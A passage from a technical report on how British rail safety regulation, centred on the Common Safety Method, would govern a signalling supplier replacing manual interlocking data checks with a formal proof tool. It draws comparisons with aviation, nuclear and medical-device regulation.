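Even if a supplier is satisfied that a tool can do its data checker's work, other organisations may have to agree before the tool replaces the checker. On Britain's main lines, Network Rail sets requirements for its suppliers, an independent assessor may examine the argument, and the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), can look into how the decision was made. Much depends on an early judgement of whether the change is "significant".

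### The Common Safety Method

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common method for assessing the risks of changes to a railway. Britain kept the regulation, with amendments, after leaving the EU, and ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) explains the British version. The method covers technical, operational and organisational changes to the mainline railway. Metros on ORR's approved list are exempt but can choose to follow it.

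Whoever makes the change is the "proposer", usually a train operator or infrastructure manager. A manufacturer can be the proposer for a new product, but its role ends when the product goes on the market. The railway that installs the product then proposes a new change for the particular site, without having to repeat the manufacturer's work. The same division could apply to a verification tool. Its developers would argue once that the tool is trustworthy, and each user would argue that they can do without a particular check.

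The proposer must also manage the risks its suppliers introduce, using contracts if necessary. So if Network Rail is the proposer of a resignalling project, it has good reason to ask which checks the supplier has dropped.

### Is the change significant?

A proposer first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer weighs six criteria. The last column below shows how they apply to a supplier that wants to replace its data checker with a proof tool.

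| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The tool in place of the data checker |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, allowing for safeguards outside the system | A dangerous error enters service if the remaining checks miss it too |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the railway or to the organisation | The supplier has not relied on a proof in this way before |
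| Complexity | How complicated the change is | The argument has to cover the tool, its properties and the remaining checks |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone can watch the effects and step in | Fewer people are looking for errors that the tool misses |
| Reversibility | Whether the proposer can go back | The checker can return for new stations, but open stations need re-examination |
| Additionality | Recent changes that seemed insignificant separately | Earlier cuts in checking count too |

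The regulation sets no thresholds or weights, so the decision depends on expert judgement. ORR suggests using novelty and complexity to measure uncertainty, and combining that with the consequence of failure. If the answer is still unclear, the proposer considers whether the change can be monitored and reversed.

Iliasov and colleagues gave three reasons for treating replacement as significant: the approach is novel, the change is complex, and in the credible worst case a serious error goes undetected. They considered advisory use not significant because the tool only supplements existing processes. That is reasonable if people keep checking as carefully as before, but the mammography experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will.

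The assessor cannot challenge the proposer's decision on significance. A proposer that wrongly calls a replacement insignificant can therefore avoid independent assessment under the method. It must still assess the risk under other safety law and record its reasons, which ORR may examine.

Operators currently summarise their decisions on whether changes are significant in annual safety reports to ORR. ORR's *Impact of ROGS*, which describes a 2025 review of Britain's main rail safety regulations, includes a proposal to abolish those reports for mainline operators. ORR could still ask for the records, but it would lose a regular prompt to do so.

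Additionality matters when a supplier drops its manual checks gradually, for example overlaps one year, points the next and signals the year after. Each step may look small, but the regulation forbids splitting a significant change into pieces to avoid the full process. Under ORR's guidance, the proposer counts changes made since it last applied that process, or since May 2013 if it never has. The staged plan for SafeCap is compatible with this rule as long as each stage takes account of the checks already dropped.

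### Three ways to accept a risk

For a significant change, the proposer identifies the hazards and shows that it has controlled each one. It can do this by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. British proposers may choose freely among these approaches and use different ones for different hazards.

A code of practice must be relevant to the hazard, available to the assessor and widely accepted in the railway sector. If it is not widely accepted, the proposer must justify it to the assessor. SafeCap's developers rely on codes of practice for their properties, which they trace to signalling standards. Codes of practice give less support for dropping a check, because EN 50716 allows a tool to replace manual work but does not specify how strong the argument for doing so must be.

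Dropping a check may depart from a code of practice. ORR accepts a departure if the proposer can demonstrate at least the same level of safety. Mandatory standards have their own procedure for departures. Most other standards have none, so the proposer may have to estimate the remaining risk explicitly or find another code or system to rely on.

The comparison approach needs a reference system that has similar functions, surroundings and interfaces and has proved acceptably safe in use. ORR warns that service history alone is unlikely to be enough for equipment that must fail very rarely. A supplier citing another company that had dropped the same check would have to show that the other company used the same kind of data and properties and kept the same other checks. SafeCap's published record would not support this comparison, because it comes from projects where people were still checking.

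The remaining method is explicit estimation, which can be qualitative or numerical. It includes numerical targets for failures of electronic equipment. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours. These targets are little help with data errors, which are systematic failures, because nobody can calculate the rate of such failures accurately.

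ORR also expects an estimate to be robust, so that small changes in its assumptions do not greatly change the safety requirements. In the earlier example with 100 errors, a team that dropped manual checks within the tool's supposed scope would lose the tool's whole benefit if just seven errors fell outside that scope. An estimate that sensitive would be a poor basis for a decision unless the supplier had strong evidence about the scope.

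#### Which level of safety is the baseline?

The same example shows why a supplier should state what it compares the new arrangement with. Dropping manual checks only within the tool's scope left far fewer errors than manual checks alone, but 0.63 more errors than advisory use.

British law requires the proposer to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, so beating the old process may not be enough. The supplier should also explain why keeping the checkers, who would remove another 0.63 errors, would be unreasonable. If those errors would only delay trains, the cost of the checkers may well be out of proportion to the benefit. If they could cause a collision, that is much harder to argue. A supplier that has used a tool as an adviser for years therefore faces a tougher comparison than one that has never used it.

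### What the assessment body does

A significant change needs an independent assessment body. According to the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), the body can be a person or an organisation, inside or outside the proposer's company, but it must be separate from the design, risk assessment, manufacture, operation and maintenance of the system it assesses.

The proposer chooses the assessment body. In Britain, an in-house body can show that it is independent by having separate line management, taking no part in developing the safety measures, and being free from undue commercial influence. The SafeCap team member who reviews the tracing of its properties would probably not meet these conditions. The body must also be accredited or formally recognised for the areas it assesses.

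ORR recommends involving the assessment body from the start. The body can then follow the hazard record and ask to watch tests. It may check a sample of the work in depth. It looks at whether the proposer defined the change adequately, whether the list of hazards appears complete, and whether the evidence shows that the safety requirements are met.

The assessment body then writes a report, but the proposer decides whether to go ahead with the change. The proposer signs a declaration that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level. It can disagree with the report if it records a clear justification. If the change needs ORR's authorisation before entering service, ORR accepts the declaration unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. ORR does not intend to act as an assessment body.

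So under the formal process, the organisation that wants the change also decides whether to accept it. This makes responsibility clear, but it also means the organisation may be able to drop a check despite an assessor's doubts.

Other British assessment bodies must recognise the report if the system operates under the same conditions and is judged by equivalent criteria for accepting risk. This could save a second supplier from paying for the same assessment of a tool. But EU countries no longer accept British reports, so a supplier that wanted to use the same argument for an SSI interlocking in Belgium or France would need another assessment there.

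### What Network Rail has required and approved

The client can be harder to convince than the formal process suggests. Minkowitz reports that when Network Rail made its data suppliers use automatic checks, it specifically asked for checks on the conditions for moving points, because faults in those conditions had caused all the known incidents.

Most of the proposed tools failed to convince Network Rail. Some relied on automatic testing that could not guarantee enough coverage. Others used general theorem provers, which required data translation and specialist skills and seemed impractical for large interlockings. Alstom succeeded by demonstrating that its tool could find known errors and could show that complex data contained no errors of that kind. Network Rail kept Alstom as an approved supplier and later hired it to check interlockings already in service.

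Network Rail was deciding whether to accept an extra check, and a demonstration on known errors was reasonable evidence for that decision. Neither its acceptance of Alstom's tool nor the industry group's approval of SafeCap allowed suppliers to drop their checkers or testers.

SYSTRA cites a Network Rail signalling standard as one of the places where people have long proposed automation. A supplier would also have to satisfy Network Rail's module on the Common Safety Method, which is compulsory unless a project gets an exemption. The amount of assurance the module requires depends on the project's risks.

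### Proof and testing in the railway software standard

EN 50716 and its predecessor, EN 50128, recommend verification techniques according to the safety integrity level (SIL). EN 50128 also listed approved combinations. At SIL 3 and 4, the approved combination for verification and testing included running the software, functional tests, a measure of test coverage, and tracing between requirements and the work that implements them. The fifth technique could be formal proof, static analysis, or an analysis of the effects of software errors.

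A project that followed this combination would therefore use proof as well as testing. This fits line 14 of the Paris metro, where the supplier kept its function tests. A supplier could propose another combination, but it had to give its reasons. A supplier working to EN 50716 should expect an assessor to ask which of the remaining tests show that the whole system works.

These standards apply most directly to software. For a station's data, the supplier must also meet the client's rules for preparing and testing signalling, which may specify particular checks and who must do them.

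### How Airbus's exception became a rule

Airbus began moving formal verification from research into its development teams in 2001, when the standard for airborne software was DO-178B. Moy and Ledinot explain that because DO-178B expected tests, Airbus presented its unit proof as an alternative method of compliance and worked with the certification authorities to get it authorised.

DO-178C followed in late 2011, with DO-333 as its supplement on formal methods. DO-333 states that formal methods may address a few objectives or be "the primary source of evidence" for many. A company that wants to use unit proof can now work towards published objectives, including the four that replace structural coverage, and no longer has to persuade an authority that proof is acceptable in principle.

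Airbus had been using proof industrially for about nine years by then. The authorities and the committee that wrote the supplement could draw on that experience, including what the company had to do about compilers, unreachable code and assumptions. A supplement written before anyone had tried the method would have been more likely to leave out one of these.

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, recognise DO-178C and its supplements in matching guidance, AC 20-115D and AMC 20-115D. Both agencies treat the standard as one acceptable means of compliance among others, so a developer with a method that DO-333 does not cover can still seek approval for it, as Airbus did. They approve each project separately. The developer has to agree its plans with the authority and show that it met the objectives, and the authority can reject the evidence.

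In aviation, then, an outside authority makes the final decision, not the organisation that wants the change.

### Nuclear power and medical devices

British nuclear regulators ask for two kinds of evidence about software that is important to safety. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers worked to suitable standards and checked their work thoroughly. The second, independent confidence-building, comes from people outside the development team, who examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. The regulators ask for this independent examination even when the developers' work was good.

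Under this approach, an interlocking supplier could replace its own data checker as part of production, but someone else would still have to examine the final data. If the supplier had replaced its checker with a proof tool, the client could not count a second run of the same tool as the independent check and would need a different tool or a person.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a framework for judging computer models that manufacturers use as evidence about medical devices. Under the framework, the risk of relying on a model depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence the manufacturer should provide that the model is credible.

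For example, a manufacturer might use a simulation to choose which sizes of an implant to test for fatigue in a laboratory. If that choice is poor, the tests may still reveal a weak design. If the manufacturer replaces the tests with the simulation, the safety decision depends much more on the simulation, which therefore needs much stronger evidence.

The FDA's framework for models of physical behaviour, such as stress in an implant, makes a distinction close to the one between advisory use and replacement. It does not cover how to assess a theorem prover. But its central idea, that greater reliance on a model requires more evidence, would fill a gap in EN 50716, which sets the same duties for a T2 tool whether it supplements other checks or is the only one left. A railway client could apply this idea by asking for more evidence each time a supplier drops another check.

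### Fixed rules or a separate argument for each case

Regulators can prescribe the checks a developer must do or let the developer argue that its own choice of checks is safe enough. DO-178C is closer to the first approach but allows alternatives, while the Common Safety Method is closer to the second but accepts codes of practice.

A developer using DO-333 knows from the start which objectives it has to meet, but a signalling supplier can spend two years on a trial and then learn that the assessor wanted it to cover different errors or use a larger sample. Agreeing the trial plan with the assessor and the client beforehand reduces this risk, but neither can promise to accept results they have not seen.

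Prescribed checks can be very expensive. Moy and Ledinot cite projects under DO-178B that spent up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They also point out that between the standard's appearance in 1992 and 2013, nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. That record is a good reason for caution about removing any prescribed activity, but it does not show which activities were responsible, so it cannot establish that every test is worth its cost.

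An individual argument lets a developer drop work that adds little, but making the argument costs money, and the first company to make one pays the most. Airbus could spread that cost over several aircraft, whereas a small signalling supplier with two or three stations a year might spend more on its safety case than it saved on checking.

**Assessors' competence.** Judging whether a proof makes a required test unnecessary takes more specialised knowledge than confirming that the supplier did the test. An experienced signalling assessor may know exactly how points should behave but have little idea how a solver could miss a violation, while a formal methods specialist may have the opposite problem. ORR allows an assessment body to consist of more than one organisation, so a proposer can appoint both kinds of expert. Someone must still judge whether the properties and the tool fit together,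 because an error in how they combine can easily fall outside both specialisms.

**Liability for a missed error.** If an error gets through after a supplier has done every customary check, the supplier can at least show that it followed accepted practice. If it dropped one of those checks, investigators will ask whether that check would have found the error. This gives managers a reason to keep checks that do little good, because they are likely to get more blame for dropping a useful check than credit for dropping a useless one.

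ORR considers that a court is likely to accept a risk assessment that complies with the Common Safety Method as suitable and sufficient under British safety law. That would satisfy the duty to assess risk but would not necessarily settle a claim for damages. ORR also warns, in its advice on organisational change, that a decision to call a change insignificant may be reviewed if the change is later implicated in an incident. A supplier's contract with the tool's developer should state who pays if the tool misses an error, but it cannot transfer the proposer's responsibility for safety.

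Individual arguments are better for the first projects that replace a check, because nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule. Once several projects have succeeded and someone has examined their failures, a rule becomes cheaper than individual arguments and fairer to smaller companies. Railways could do as aviation did and turn accepted safety cases into an industry standard on when proof may replace a named check. If the standard became widely accepted, later proposers could use it as a code of practice. It would have to state which kind of interlocking and which properties it covers, and which checks must remain, or suppliers might apply it where the original arguments do not hold.

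### British rules under review

In Britain, the 2025 review concluded that the rail safety regulations were working well, but it made 11 recommendations. ORR is updating its guidance on the regulations and the Common Safety Method to explain how existing duties apply to digital technology, including AI, and expects to publish it by the end of 2026. The review also recommended consulting on whether domestic operators' safety management systems should have to cover human and organisational factors. Such a requirement could encourage operators to consider how people's skill and attention change when a tool takes over part of their work.

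The regulation may also change, as the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which produces standards for Britain's railways, expects an updated version. In an April 2026 note to its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, RSSB says it plans to review the guidance again towards the end of the year, after the new regulation appears.

ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* promises to keep assurance processes fit for purpose without unnecessary barriers to innovation. ORR's *Reform of regulators and regulation* mentions possible regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new approaches under supervision. A sandbox would suit a trial that assigns stations at random to full or reduced checking. A supplier preparing a safety case now should record which version of the regulation and guidance it used, and ask its assessor whether a new version would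 change the decision on significance or the evidence required.
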